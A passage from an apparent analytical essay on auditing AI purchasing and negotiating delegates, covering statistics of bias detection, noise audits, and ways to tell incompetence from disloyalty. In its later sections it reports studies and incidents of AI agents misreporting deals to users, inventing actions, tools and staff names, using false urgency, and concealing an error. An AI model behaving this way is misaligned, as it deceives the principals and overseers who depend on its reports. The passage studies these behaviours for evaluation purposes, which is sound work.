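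An average can also hide biases that offset each other. If a delegate overpays foreign suppliers by $10 and underpays domestic ones by $10, its average shortfall may be zero even though it makes the same mistake with every foreign supplier. The principal can look for such biases by splitting the record by type of deal, but if she tests 20 types at the usual 5% significance level, she should expect about one false alarm.

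### How many deals it takes

Four purchases can't establish a lean of $2, since one more bargain would wipe it out. Suppose the shortfalls have a standard deviation of $20. Researchers usually accept a 5% chance of reporting a lean that isn't there (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that is (the power). On the normal curve, these two choices correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors, and the number of independent deals needed is

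*n* = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 20 / 2)² = 28² = 784

A firm that buys three things a week would need five years to collect that many, and its delegate would probably have changed models several times by then. Because the lean is squared in the formula, halving it quadruples the number of deals:

| Lean per deal | Deals needed |
|---|---|
| $10 | 32 |
| $5 | 126 |
| $2 | 784 |
| $1 | 3,136 |

Comparing two delegates on the same items takes fewer deals, because differences between the items cancel out. If the gap between the two delegates' prices has a standard deviation of $5, the firm can detect an average difference of $2 with about 49 items. This is partly why Anthropic could detect gaps of about $2.50 in Project Deal with 161 items.

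### What distorts the record

The calculation assumes that the principal knows the benchmark, which she usually doesn't. If her estimates are too high on some deals and too low on others, with a standard deviation of $15, the overall standard deviation would rise from $20 to $25 and the number of deals she needs from 784 to 1,225. If she sets every benchmark $2 too low, a perfect delegate will appear to have a directional error of $2, and more data will make her more confident in that false conclusion.

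Researchers can avoid much of this problem by building the counterparty themselves. In *TERMS-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 13 AI agents through 1,800 price negotiations each, against a program whose reservation value and rules they knew. This let them calculate the best strategy and measure how far each agent fell short of it, though they note that the strategy is best only for their simulator. A firm dealing with real suppliers can instead try a low and a high benchmark and check whether the errors lean the same way under both. It can also have a skilled human handle a random sample of the deals for comparison.

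A record of deals is misleading without the failed negotiations, which often leave no invoice. In the desk example, the desks cost $5 too much on average although the bids were right. A delegate that drives counterparties away can look excellent on the deals it does complete. GlobeNewswire's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes a competition with over 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which one entrant was told to win by ruthless tactics. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to gain much.

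Logging every negotiation, including each bid and refusal, fixes this. If a negotiation fails when a competent delegate would have closed the deal, the shortfall is the whole gain that the principal missed. Zhang and colleagues account for these failures by multiplying the share of possible deals that an agent closes by the share of the available gain that it wins in those deals. An agent that wins 70% of the gain but closes only half its deals scores 35%. One that bargains less hard, winning 45% but closing 95%, scores about 43%. When no price suits both sides, the right result is no deal, so they count agreements in those cases separately, as errors.

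Rare large losses can hide a small directional bias. A single $5,000 loss among 784 deals raises the average shortfall by more than $6, three times the $2 bias the firm is trying to detect. If one deal in 500 loses that much, the standard deviation rises from $20 to about $224, and the firm would need nearly 99,000 deals to detect the bias.

A median, the middle value when the shortfalls are put in order, hardly changes when one of them is enormous. A trimmed mean leaves out, say, the highest and lowest 5% and averages the rest. The median can hide a lean, though. If a delegate pays the right price nine times out of ten and $20 too much the tenth time, its lean is $2 but its median shortfall is zero. Both measures also discount the largest losses, which may account for most of the money lost, so the firm should list those separately with their cost.

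Finally, 784 deals may contain far less information than the formula assumes. Suppose 28 employees each use the same delegate for 28 purchases, and 5% of the variance comes from differences between employees, perhaps because some write vaguer mandates. Statisticians divide the number of deals by

1 + (*m* − 1)ρ

where *m* is the number of deals per employee and ρ is that 5%. The divisor is 2.35, so the 784 purchases are worth only about 334 independent ones. A simple repair, known as clustering, is to average each employee's deals and treat the 28 averages as the data.

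If every delegate runs on one model, a thousand deals can show that this model errs in one direction, but they are close to a single observation about AI delegates in general. The log should therefore record the model and its version, so that the firm doesn't average deals from before and after an update.

### Noise audits and replay

Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who wrote *Noise* (2021), recommend measuring random error with a noise audit, which needs no benchmark. Many judges independently assess the same case, and the spread of their answers is the noise. strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* reports the results from an insurance company, where underwriters set prices for identical policies and adjusters set payouts for identical claims. The median difference was 55% for the underwriters and 43% for the adjusters. In Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman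 recalls asking the company's executives how far two randomly chosen underwriters would differ, and they said about 10%.

A noise audit measures how much judges' decisions vary, so it can't detect a bias they all share. If every underwriter charges 20% too much for the same policy, their prices agree perfectly. Finding the bias requires a benchmark for the correct price.

Auditing an AI delegate is cheaper than auditing human underwriters, dozens of whom have to stop work to price imaginary policies. The firm can replay a deal by restoring the mandate and the record as they stood just before a decision, then running the delegate 50 times from that point. If the delegate ordered 51 chairs instead of one, and does so again in 30 of the 50 replays, the firm has a fault it can reproduce and study. If the error never recurs, it was probably a rare slip, though 50 clean runs can't rule out a failure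 rate of a few percent.

According to Insurance Thought Leadership's *Our Big Problem Noise*, the book regards algorithms as nearly free of noise, because the same information almost always leads to the same decision. That is true of a pricing formula, but a language model's results can vary even with deliberate randomness turned off. Users also can't always turn it off. In the medical-records study *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 rejected the setting that controls it, at least through the service that the researchers used. A firm should replay deals with the settings it uses for live ones, because the noise it measures under other settings may not match the noise in its live deals.

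Replaying a whole negotiation is harder, since the real seller won't repeat it 50 times. The firm can use another AI agent as the seller, but then part of the variation comes from the substitute. Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) solved this by using AI agents for everyone. Employees in six offices each gave away a book, and agents traded the books for them after a short chat about their tastes. The participants also ranked ten books, which gave Anthropic a benchmark for the agents' choices. The agents ordered 61% of pairs of books as their principals did, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions, and concluded that the market fell short mainly because agents knew too little about their principals, and less because of how they traded.

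A firm can also reword the mandate without changing its meaning and see whether the results change, as *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) does for tests of agents that use software tools. If "spend no more than $500" and "my limit is $500" lead to different prices, some of the seemingly random error comes from the wording.

When the firm is checking for directional error, new deals are more useful than replays of old ones. Suppose the shortfall has a variance of 400, of which 300 comes from differences between mandates and 100 from chance within each one. If the firm runs 100 mandates once, the average shortfall has a standard error of $2. Running each of them ten times reduces this only to $1.76, while running 1,000 different mandates once reduces it to $0.63. *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) reports a similar imbalance in a test that put 250 questions to three models five times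 each and counted the brands they recommended. About 84% of the variance came from differences between combinations of model and question, and only 16% from differences between repeats of the same one.

But a single run can badly mislead a firm that is testing a change. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reports an estimated effect that went from +23.3 percentage points to −9.3 when the researchers repeated the experiment. An AI judge they used changed its verdict on 16.2% of items when given them again, so a firm that has an AI score its deals should repeat the scoring too.

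### How much depends on who wrote the instructions

Variation between deals may come from the people who wrote the agents' instructions. In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra had each participant write instructions for an AI buyer and an AI seller of a used Toyota Camry. The seller could trade the car in elsewhere for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so there was $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions as often as they liked, and earned a larger bonus the more their agents won. The agents then negotiated with other participants' agents. Everyone had the same information and the same goal, so if the instructions made no difference, deals would vary only because of the model's own randomness.

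*Agentic Interactions*, Bronevetsky's (2026) notes on a talk by Imas, reports that who wrote the instructions accounted for about 73% of the variation in results. Demographics, personality and other measured traits explained about 17%, and a numerical summary of the text of the instructions explained 63%. These last two figures must overlap, since they add up to more than 73%. Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent well "machine fluency".

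The results also varied at least as much as when people bargained for themselves. eLLMo's *Human Heterogeneity in Agentic Markets* reports 16.5% higher variance with AI agents, and an even split of the $4,000 in about 14% of their deals, compared with 35% of deals between humans. eLLMo sells simulated customers that depend on careful instructions, so it has a commercial interest in this result.

Any analysis of a record therefore has to cluster deals by principal. If the principal accounted for even half of the variance, the 784 purchases by 28 employees would carry only as much information as about 54 independent deals. A directional error may also come from the principal. A manager who always tells her delegate to close quickly will probably overpay regularly, and a better model may not help much.

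In Anthropic's Project Swap, the model affected an agent's negotiating results more than the instructions did, whereas Imas and colleagues found that better models changed little. Both findings can be right, because the relative effect depends on how much the models and the instructions differ within each study. Imas and colleagues collected playbooks from many people of varying skill, while Anthropic chose the instructions for its re-runs itself. A study that compared a very weak model with a very strong one would naturally find that the model matters more.

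### Leans in recent models

Several studies have found biases in AI negotiators. A common one is anchoring, in which the opening price pulls the final price towards it. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had models sell to copies of themselves 100 times, and the seller always made the first offer. The correlation between opening and final prices was 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, where 1 would mean that the two prices always ranked in the same order.

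These figures probably overstate the effect. Ríos and colleagues expressed the opening and final prices as positions between the seller's cost and the buyer's limit, which changed from game to game. If every seller opened at 50 and every pair settled at 48, the opening price would explain nothing, but the two positions would still rise and fall together. The sellers' opening prices clustered around 50 and other round numbers, whatever their costs.

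Changing the opening price and observing the effect is more convincing. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (2025) did this with GPT-4o as both buyer and seller, and buyers paid more when the seller used a high opening price as an anchor. Yet they expressed more satisfaction in 32 of 50 cases, apparently because they had talked the seller down from a higher figure. A delegate's own opinion of a deal is therefore a poor measure of its quality. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 resisted the anchor better, paying less than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 cases, a split that chance would produce less than 1% of the time.

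Random and directional error can also occur together. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) likewise found that higher opening prices generally led to higher final ones. It also describes a buyer that offered $480, dropped to $475 and then $450, and went back to $480. Smaller models were especially prone to such reversals.

Other biases depend on whether the model is buying or selling. In a larger set of games, Ríos and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the second-best seller of six models but clearly underperformed as a buyer. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations over supply contracts with nine models from three companies. When a model negotiated with itself, the buyer's average share of the gain was 40% for OpenAI's models, 50% for Google's and 70% for Alibaba's Qwen models. If individual splits have a standard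 deviation of 20 percentage points, about ten deals would be enough to detect an average 20 points away from an even split.

But an even split isn't necessarily the right benchmark. The buyer in these negotiations knew more about demand than the seller, and in bargaining theory the more patient side should get more. If a competent buyer in a weak position could expect only 30%, 40% is a good result. Liang and Xu told the agents how patient each side was, and these settings explained 90% of the variation that their design produced in the split. A firm comparing delegates has to hold such settings constant.

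A 70% share for the buyer could mean that Qwen buys well or sells badly. In Liang and Xu's matches between different companies' models, the top Qwen model kept only 27% of the gain as a seller, which suggests that poor selling accounts for much of the buyer's share. A firm that used this model for sales would have seen within a few dozen deals that the results strongly favored buyers.

The firm could not have learned from the record why the deals leaned toward buyers. Alibaba runs online marketplaces, and a suspicious seller might think that the company benefits when buyers get low prices. There is no evidence that Alibaba trained Qwen with this in mind, and the figures would be the same if the model conceded too easily when selling or had been instructed to close every deal. More deals would make the estimate of the lean more precise, but they would not help the firm tell these three explanations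 apart.

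## How can repeated incompetence be told from disloyalty?

Suppose a delegate buys from two platforms, A and B, and each has the better offer about half the time. Over a month the delegate picks the wrong platform 20 times, and 15 of these errors favour A. If it errs at random, each error has a 50% chance of favouring A, and a split of exactly 15 to 5 has a probability of about 1.5%. If it steers business to A, so that 75% of its errors go that way, the same split has a probability of about 20%. Steering therefore explains the record about 14 times better than chance does:

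(0.75^15 × 0.25^5) / 0.5^20 ≈ 13.7

This slightly overstates the case for steering, because 75% is the rate that best fits the record. If every rate from 50% to 100% were equally likely under steering, the figure would fall to about 6.

Now suppose nobody gains from sales on A, and the delegate simply prefers the top row of a results page, where A's offers usually appear. If this habit also sends 75% of the errors to A, the split again has a probability of 20%, and the habit explains the record as well as steering does. A principal who thought the habit twice as likely as steering before she saw the errors should still think so afterwards. More errors of the same kind, even 150 out of 200, would rule out chance but would not favor either explanation over the other, because both produce the same bias.

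To tell them apart, she has to change something, such as by swapping the two platforms' places on the page. A delegate with the top-row habit should then favour B in 75% of its errors, while one that steers should keep favouring A at that rate. If 15 of the next 20 errors favour A, that result is 3^10, or 59,049, times as likely under steering as under the habit. Even 12 out of 20 would give a ratio of 81.

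### Three studies of human agents

Economists have the same difficulty with people, and one solution is to compare how agents handle their own property with how they handle a client's. An estate agent who sells a client's house earns a small share of the price, say 1.5%. If another week on the market would raise the price by $10,000, she gains only $150 by waiting, so she has a reason to recommend a quick sale. When she sells her own house, she keeps the whole $10,000. Levitt and Syverson (2008), in *Market Distortions When Agents Are Better Informed*, found that agents' own homes sold for 3.7% more than clients' homes and stayed on the market 9.5 days longer, after allowing for the houses' recorded features. Incompetence can't easily explain this, because an agent is just as skilled when she works for a client.

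But agents may simply own nicer houses than their clients. Liu, Nowak and colleagues (2020), in *Asymmetric or Incomplete Information about Asset Values?*, used the wording of listings to capture qualities that ordinary housing data leave out. In the 2018 version of their paper, agents in Phoenix and Atlanta also seemed to get 3% to 4% more for their own homes, but the premium disappeared once the analysis included the text of the listings. Levitt and Syverson's idea is still a good one, but it requires comparing houses of similar quality.

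A study of financial advisers found nearly the opposite. Many advisers earn commissions on the funds they sell, and critics blame this for expensive advice. *The Misguided Beliefs of Financial Advisors* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2021) compared Canadian advisers' personal investments with those of their clients. The 2018 version covers 3,276 advisers and 488,263 clients of two firms between 1999 and 2013. Both groups traded often, bought funds that had recently done well, and put less than 2% of their money into passive funds such as index funds. The funds charged clients an average of 2.36% a year and advisers 2.43%. After fees, both groups trailed the benchmarks by about 3% a year.

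A cunning adviser might hold bad funds himself in order to sell them to clients. To check this, Linnainmaa and colleagues followed more than 400 advisers who stopped advising, most of whom kept a portfolio at their old firm. They no longer had clients to impress, but they kept buying funds that were just as expensive for their type, and they traded more than before. The average adviser would also have earned about 0.75 percentage points more a year by copying his clients' portfolios exactly. So most of these advisers seem to have believed their own advice. But *Costly Financial Advice* (Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero, 2015), an earlier version of the study, reports that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves.

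Public officials don't buy printers or petrol for themselves in the same way, so the third study looks at whether they accept help. *Active and passive waste in government spending* (Bandiera, Prat and Valletti, 2009) distinguishes active waste, which benefits the official who causes it (for instance, through a bribe), from passive waste, which benefits nobody (for instance, when red tape makes him overpay). Among the Italian public bodies studied, central government paid at least 22% more for standardized goods than semi-autonomous agencies did.

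Italy had set up a national procurement agency whose deals public bodies could use instead of finding their own suppliers. Bandiera and colleagues reasoned that an official who takes bribes from his usual supplier would avoid the agency to keep the bribes coming, while one who overpays because he is bad at purchasing should welcome the help. If the bodies that pay the most are also the most likely to switch, their waste is probably passive. On this basis they attribute 83% of the waste to passive causes. The inference could be wrong, since a corrupt official might switch to avoid having his prices compared with the agency's. But the study shows how to learn about motives without catching anyone taking a bribe.

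### Tests for an agent with no money of its own

An AI delegate has no house of its own to sell or pension to invest, but a tester can run experiments on it that economists can't run on people, such as giving it the same purchase again with one detail changed. Because the goods are identical, this also avoids the problem with the estate agents' houses. The table lists five possible changes and the results that each explanation predicts.

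| Change | If the delegate is incompetent | If it serves another interest |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | It favours the same offers as before | It favours the new beneficiary |
| Whether the principal is watching | It makes as many errors as before | It makes fewer errors when watched |
| What it knows | It makes fewer errors once it has the missing fact | It carries on as before |
| How hard the task is | It makes few errors on easy tasks | It still favours one side on easy tasks |
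| Which model it runs on | Some unconnected companies' models make similar errors | Models from companies with no stake don't favour that side |

Each of these results is evidence, but none is proof.

The tester needs a real change in who benefits, such as the maker signing or ending a deal with a platform, and should compare the same model version before and after. Telling the delegate that platform B now pays the commission isn't enough. If its maker trained it to favour A, it may have no information about commissions and will go on favouring A whatever the tester says. The tester can also have the delegate buy for its own maker, which is the closest equivalent of an estate agent selling their own house. If Operator had also paid $31.43 for eggs for OpenAI's own kitchen, that would have suggested error, as with the Canadian advisers, whereas paying that much only for customers would have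 suggested disloyalty.

One test is to supply the missing fact, which serves the same purpose as the Italian procurement agency. The tester might show the full price, including fees, next to every offer. If the overpayments stop, the delegate probably lacked the figure or couldn't work it out. If they continue, the delegate may still be honest, like the Canadian advisers who bought expensive funds even though they could easily have looked up the evidence against them. A stricter test asks the delegate to write down which offer is cheaper before it buys. If it names the right one and then buys the other, with no reason in its mandate to do so, an innocent explanation is much less likely.

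Whether a delegate errs on easy or hard purchases is a weaker test. If it sends the customer to a $30 kettle when an identical one costs $10 on the same screen, ordinary confusion is not enough to explain the choice. But a clean record on easy purchases doesn't show that the delegate is loyal, because a disloyal one would do best to steer only where nobody is likely to notice. More generally, an agent that recognised a test could feign inability, and the principal then couldn't rely on any of these results.

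Swapping the model is the easiest test for a customer to run, but the results are hard to interpret. If models from three unconnected companies all tend to choose platform A, the cause is probably in the page or the mandate. If only one does, it may have been trained to do so or may have an unintended bias. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to choose from different columns of the same shop page, and nobody has suggested that their makers gain from this.

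### The user-presence experiment

The remaining test is to watch the delegate. *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around* (Pan, Lyu and colleagues, October 2026) compared agents that negotiated alone with agents whose user was present. It used seven games, including selling a bicycle, dividing $100 and sharing camping supplies. Eight models each played 100 rounds of every game in each condition, for 11,200 runs in total. The same model represented both sides.

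In the condition without a user, the agent received the user's preferences in its instructions. In the other condition, GPT-5.6 Terra played the user for one side. It gave the agent guidance at the start, answered its questions in a private channel, and had to approve the final deal, but it couldn't see what the two agents wrote to each other. GPT-5.6 Sol read the transcripts and marked several kinds of misbehaviour.

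Agents with a user won 13.7% more on average, but they also told their users things that weren't true. The table shows the share of runs in which each model misreported the negotiation to its user or left out an important alternative, and the share in which it claimed to have done something it hadn't.

| Model | Misreported (%) | Invented an action (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46.0 | 14.6 |
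| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15.1 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 14.9 | 3.0 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.6 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 4.9 | 0.7 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 4.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | 13.0 | 3.3 |

Agents also pressed their users with false urgency in 2.5% of runs on average, for example by setting a two-minute deadline in a game without a time limit. These categories overlap, and 14.3% of runs contained at least one. Haiku accounts for much of this, since the other seven models misreported in only about 8% of runs. A GPT model judged the runs and the two GPT models scored best, so favouritism may explain a little of the gap. The judge's marks agreed fairly well with one researcher's on 20 negotiations.

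The 14.3% isn't evidence that agents deceive the people who watch them, because an agent with no user has nobody to misreport to, so its rate is zero by definition. Pan and colleagues could compare the two conditions only on misbehaviour towards the other side, such as misstating an earlier offer. That rose from 2.6% of runs without a user to 5.5% with one. A disloyal agent should behave better when its principal is present, but these agents behaved somewhat worse.

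The agents also gained nothing measurable from misreporting. The correlation between misreporting and the agent's payout was 0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. This is evidence against misreporting as a bargaining tactic, though an agent could have other reasons for it, such as getting its user's approval and finishing the task.

Pan and colleagues also varied what the user did. A passive user who answered every message with something like "I'll leave it to you" didn't improve payouts at all, but agents still misbehaved towards this user in 8.6% of runs. They ran three more variations on four of the models, where the ordinary rate was 13.4%:

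- When the user could read the agents' messages to each other, the rate was 13.9%.
- When the agent knew the user's preferences from the start, it was 15.8%.
- When the user no longer had to approve the deal, it fell to 4.3%.

The fall to 4.3% could simply be because the agent no longer has to describe the deal to get approval, so it has one fewer chance to describe it wrongly. The 13.9% also counts against deliberate lying, at least if the agents knew their users could check, because a liar would presumably have been more careful.

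Most of the evidence suggests that the agent is responding to changed inputs rather than acting on a motive. A user's presence adds messages, a second channel and an approval step, all of which the agent has to track. Longer negotiations account for about a third of the increase in misbehaviour towards the other side. Pan and colleagues don't claim to know what explains the rest, but a user's presence changes more than the length of the negotiation.

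In one transcript that looks more like disloyalty, two agents were dividing books, hats and a ball, and the other side offered the user both hats. The agent told its user that the offer was both hats and the ball, and the user told it to accept. In its private reasoning, the agent then noticed the mistake. But when it asked for final approval, it told the user that "the system" was asking it to confirm a different deal, and the user refused. Pan and colleagues describe this as a failure to admit the error. However, in its private reasoning at that last step, the agent again treated the false version as the deal it had accepted, so it may have confused itself a second time.

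An experiment that keeps the agent's inputs the same would give a clearer answer. The agent would be asked for the same reports and receive the same replies in both conditions, but in one it would believe that the reports go to a user who can reject the deal, and in the other to an automatic log that nobody reads. Counting how many misreports make the deal look better and how many make it look worse would also help. A confused agent should make both kinds of error about equally often, while one seeking approval should mostly make the deal look better. For example, a buyer's agent in the study told its user that the seller wouldn't go any lower, which the seller had never said.

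### An invented tool and an invented team

Andon Labs had the same problem with its vending machines, and wrote in its August 2025 report that "deception can be hard to tell from hallucination and forgetfulness". Its agents sometimes gave customers false information about their orders. They usually apologised and corrected themselves when someone pointed this out, but a few cases looked more deliberate.

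In one of these, an employee named Axel asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was using Amazon. It replied that a script logged in to the company's account, put the product in the cart and left the last button for a human to press. No such script existed. When Axel asked whether it was lying, it said that it didn't intend to deceive him and that the script ran on a server he couldn't see. He asked for details, and it gave him a name, amz_cart_stager, and a list of inputs. When he finally threatened to replace its model or shut it down, it promised to stop filling carts in advance unless he turned that feature back on, but it never admitted that the feature didn't exist.

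In another, Lukas, also from Andon Labs, asked an agent running on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, who made sure prices were fair. The agent described a pricing and finance team with four roles, and Lukas asked for the members' names. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had no actual names and shouldn't make up real ones, but it then chose four anyway, starting with Alex Martinez as pricing lead. The same model later claimed to have found a safety inspection report that didn't exist. It reasoned that it couldn't send email but could say it had, and told Lukas the PDF was on its way.

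The gpt-oss-20b agent's written reasoning shows that it had the relevant fact and stated something else, so missing information can't explain the false names. Andon Labs published no reasoning for the cart tool case, and that agent may have been keeping its story consistent with its earlier messages, which were in its record. A tester could replay the conversation from just before Axel's first question, with a list of the agent's real tools added. Ignorance would be a good explanation for the original claim if the agent no longer claimed to have the script, and a much weaker one if it claimed the script again.

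But a delegate can lie without being disloyal, because the lie may not serve anyone else's interests. Neither the script nor the pricing team made anyone any money. Nearly all the deception Andon Labs found consisted of making something up to please the person asking. Lying still gives a principal good reason to worry, because she relies on the delegate's reports to learn of its other errors.

### The wish to please and the provider's interest

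A trained tendency to please falls between incompetence and conflict of interest, and Anthropic suspects Claudius has one. One test is to vary who is speaking. A delegate that is bad at arithmetic should make the same mistakes whoever asks, while one with a tendency to please should agree with a customer who requests a discount and then with an owner who forbids discounts. Claudius did roughly this with its discount codes.

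That test can detect a wish to please, but it doesn't settle how to classify the loss. It seems most sensible to look at what the delegate does once it knows the cost. If it has worked out that a sale will lose $20 and makes it anyway because the customer asked nicely, it is putting the customer before its principal, and the loss is a conflict loss even though nobody planned it. If it stops as soon as it sees the figure, the loss came from not checking, which is incompetence.

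On the present evidence, most of these losses look like incompetence. Andon Labs' agents, including the one behind Happy Hour, did better when someone reminded them of profit, but they may have been trying to please that person. A better test would put the cost in the stock list, so that the agent sees it without anyone asking for anything. Anthropic did this with Claudius, but made too many other changes at once to isolate the effect.

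A bias that serves the provider is harder to detect by testing the delegate. Suppose a company builds five versions of a shopping agent, all instructed to serve only the customer. Each version has an accidental habit, and one of these habits favours a retailer that pays the company commission. The company releases that version because it earns the most. The agent could pass every test of its own loyalty. It would make the same errors when buying for the company and when nobody was watching, and it might well stop making them if a tester gave it the right fact.

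Linnainmaa and colleagues note that an advisory firm could profit by hiring advisers who sincerely believe in expensive funds. They doubt that this explains their own results, because the advisers were franchisees whom the firms barely screened. An AI company, by contrast, chooses which version of its agent to release. If it chose a version for the commission it would earn, the customers' losses come from a conflict of interest, even if the agent itself is not disloyal.

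Evidence that a company prefers errors in its own favor would have to come from the company's conduct. An investigator could compare the versions it tested with the one it released, or sort its known errors by who gains from them and check how long each kind lasts. A company that fixes undercharging within a week but leaves equally simple overcharging alone for six months has shown that preference, whatever its agent was trying to do.

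## Do incompetence and conflicting interests call for different remedies?

When an agent's interests differ from the principal's, economists usually recommend paying the agent for results. A bonus can make a lazy salesperson work harder, but it does much less for one who can't do arithmetic. An AI delegate has no use for money. A few other remedies, such as a spending limit, help whatever the cause of the loss.

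### How much to pay for results

In the standard model, a salesperson's weekly output depends on effort and luck:

*x* = θ*e* + ε

Here *e* is the number of extra hours she works, θ is what each of those hours brings in, and ε is luck, which averages zero and has a variance of σ². Her employer pays a fixed salary plus a share *b* of the output. Each extra hour is harder than the last, and the total effort is as bad for her as losing *ce*²/2 in pay. She also dislikes uncertain pay, and *r* measures how much. The risk is as bad for her as losing another *rb*²σ²/2.

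She works until another hour costs her as much as it earns her. This happens when *b*θ = *ce*, so she puts in *b*θ/*c* extra hours. Her employer then looks for the share that makes their combined gain as large as possible, since the salary only divides that gain between them. The gain is output minus the costs of effort and risk:

θ*e* − *ce*²/2 − *rb*²σ²/2

Replacing *e* with *b*θ/*c* and finding the *b* that maximises the result gives

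*b* = θ² / (θ² + *rc*σ²)

Suppose an extra hour brings in $100, *c* is 20, *r* is 0.001, and luck typically moves weekly output by $500 (σ). The best share is two thirds, and she works 3.3 extra hours. If luck moves output by $1,000 instead, the best share falls to one third and she works 1.7 extra hours. She would work harder for a larger share, but she would also want more salary to make up for the risk, and this would cost her employer more than the extra work is worth. *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)* (Gibbons, 2001) describes the classic model as a trade-off between incentives and insurance.

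In this model, pay changes *e* but not θ, which reflects ability. If the salesperson brings in only $50 an hour, the best share at the lower level of luck is again one third. Random errors add to σ² and so reduce the share too. A directional error, such as always forgetting to bill for delivery, takes the same amount off her output however hard she works, so it doesn't affect the best share. An employer who raises the bonus because his staff are clumsy is therefore doing the opposite of what the model implies. But over a longer period a bonus may encourage people to learn, and Gibbons reviews newer models in which agents invest in their own capabilities.

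The evidence supports only part of this theory. Prendergast (1999) found that workers' output responds strongly to performance pay. But according to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), research hasn't convincingly shown that employers use less performance pay when results are more uncertain, and in a range of occupations they seem to use more. One possible reason is that employers who can't tell what their staff should be doing have little choice but to pay for results.

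### Why the model doesn't fit an AI delegate

Several of the model's assumptions fail for an AI delegate. Because money doesn't motivate it, changing *b* has no effect and *r* has no obvious meaning. Setting *r* to zero gives the delegate a 100% share, so it would keep everything it earns.

The nearest equivalent of effort is how long the model reasons before it acts. The customer or the provider pays for that reasoning, not the model. A principal can often get more effort by choosing a setting with more reasoning, without having to motivate anyone. Urging the delegate to try harder is a poor substitute. In Project Deal, instructions to bargain aggressively had no measurable effect on prices, and Anthropic attributes the recovery of its vending business more to procedures than to pressure from a manager.

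A bonus gives a salesperson a reason to use the skill she already has, but the rewards developers use in training change the model itself, including what it can do. The Qwen model that learned to resist a begging seller got better at bargaining because of such rewards. But an ordinary customer can't retrain a model after a bad purchase.

The company that provides the delegate does respond to money. If it charges a flat monthly fee, it saves money when its model reasons less, which gives it a conflict of interest over effort. If it has to refund customers for its delegate's mistakes, it has a reason to fix them. Suppose a delegate makes a million purchases a year and a fault costs customers an average of $2 per purchase. A provider that has to refund the full $2 million should be willing to spend up to that much on a repair that lasts a year, while one that pays nothing may not bother. A large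 provider can also absorb ordinary swings in its results, so its *r* is small, and the formula suggests that it should bear most of the cost. But a fault that hits every customer at once is harder to absorb, and full refunds would leave customers with less reason to write clear mandates.

### Agents who are honest but make mistakes

Some management scholars have extended agency theory to cover errors. Michael Jensen, who wrote the classic account of the theory with Meckling, later argued that people have trouble seeing errors that are painful to admit. Jensen (1994) treats the resulting self-control problems as a second major source of agency costs, alongside conflicts of interest.

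In *The principal's other problems*, Hendry (2002) assumes that agents are honest and dutiful and considers two remaining difficulties: the agent may be incompetent, and the principal may struggle to specify what she wants. Hendry claims that, with one exception, these assumptions lead to essentially the same predictions as the standard theory. If so, many arrangements that look like defences against selfishness may be responses to the difficulty of delegating anything.

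The claim holds up well for several common arrangements. A principal has reason to check references, watch the work and limit spending whether her agent is dishonest or incompetent, and some residual loss will remain in both cases.

It holds up less well for incentive pay. A completely dutiful salesperson would work θ/*c* extra hours, or five in the example, whatever her share, because this number maximises the combined gain. A bonus would then only expose her to risk, so the best share is zero. Hendry's abstract doesn't name the exception, but incentive pay is an obvious candidate. The contracts might still look alike in practice, because an honest agent can learn from a bonus what the principal values. For example, a salesperson can learn more from a bonus for repeat orders than from being told to "look after the customers".

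A principal can't infer from a safeguard's popularity that it will solve her own problem, because similar arrangements can produce different results. Italy's procurement agency, for example, offered every public body the same help, but a corrupt official had a reason to refuse it.

Hendry's starting point has some experimental support. In *Beyond Self-Interest*, Shiyyab, Alnabi and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment on company directors' decisions and found that limited competence and unclear objectives can both lead to flawed decisions, regardless of whether the directors were independent or knew more than the shareholders.

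Incompetence can also make a conflict of interest harder to control. *Bureaucratic capacity, delegation, and political reform* (Huber and McCarty, 2004) models politicians who pass laws and officials who carry them out. In the model, officials with low capacity have less incentive to comply, because they may break the law even when they try to follow it.

In an invented example, the law lets an official pay at most $100 for a printer, but she would rather pay a friend $120. Each dollar she aims below $120 lowers her satisfaction by the equivalent of $1, and the fine for exceeding the limit is $40. If she is skilled, the final price lands within $5 of her target, so she can be sure of avoiding the fine by aiming for $95. She complies because she loses only $25 worth of satisfaction, which is less than the fine.

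A clumsy official's price can land anywhere within $40 of her target with equal probability. To be sure of avoiding the fine, she would have to aim for $60, which costs her $60. If she aims for $120, her price falls within the limit by luck a quarter of the time, so her expected fine is only $30. She therefore ignores the limit. The fine would have to exceed $80 to make her comply, compared with $25 for the skilled official.

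The same reasoning applies to a company whose shopping agent steers customers to a favoured retailer and also misreads fees. If a regulator fines the company for every overcharge, it will still be fined for misread fees after it stops the steering, so stopping saves it less than it would if its agent were accurate. Making the agent more accurate would strengthen the company's incentive to be honest. Huber and McCarty also warn of a trap in which politicians whose officials have low capacity gain little from reforming the bureaucracy or the courts, and so reform neither.

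### Which remedy fits which cause

The table compares how the main remedies affect incompetence loss ("error") and conflict loss ("conflict").

| Remedy | Effect on error | Effect on conflict | Helps with both? |
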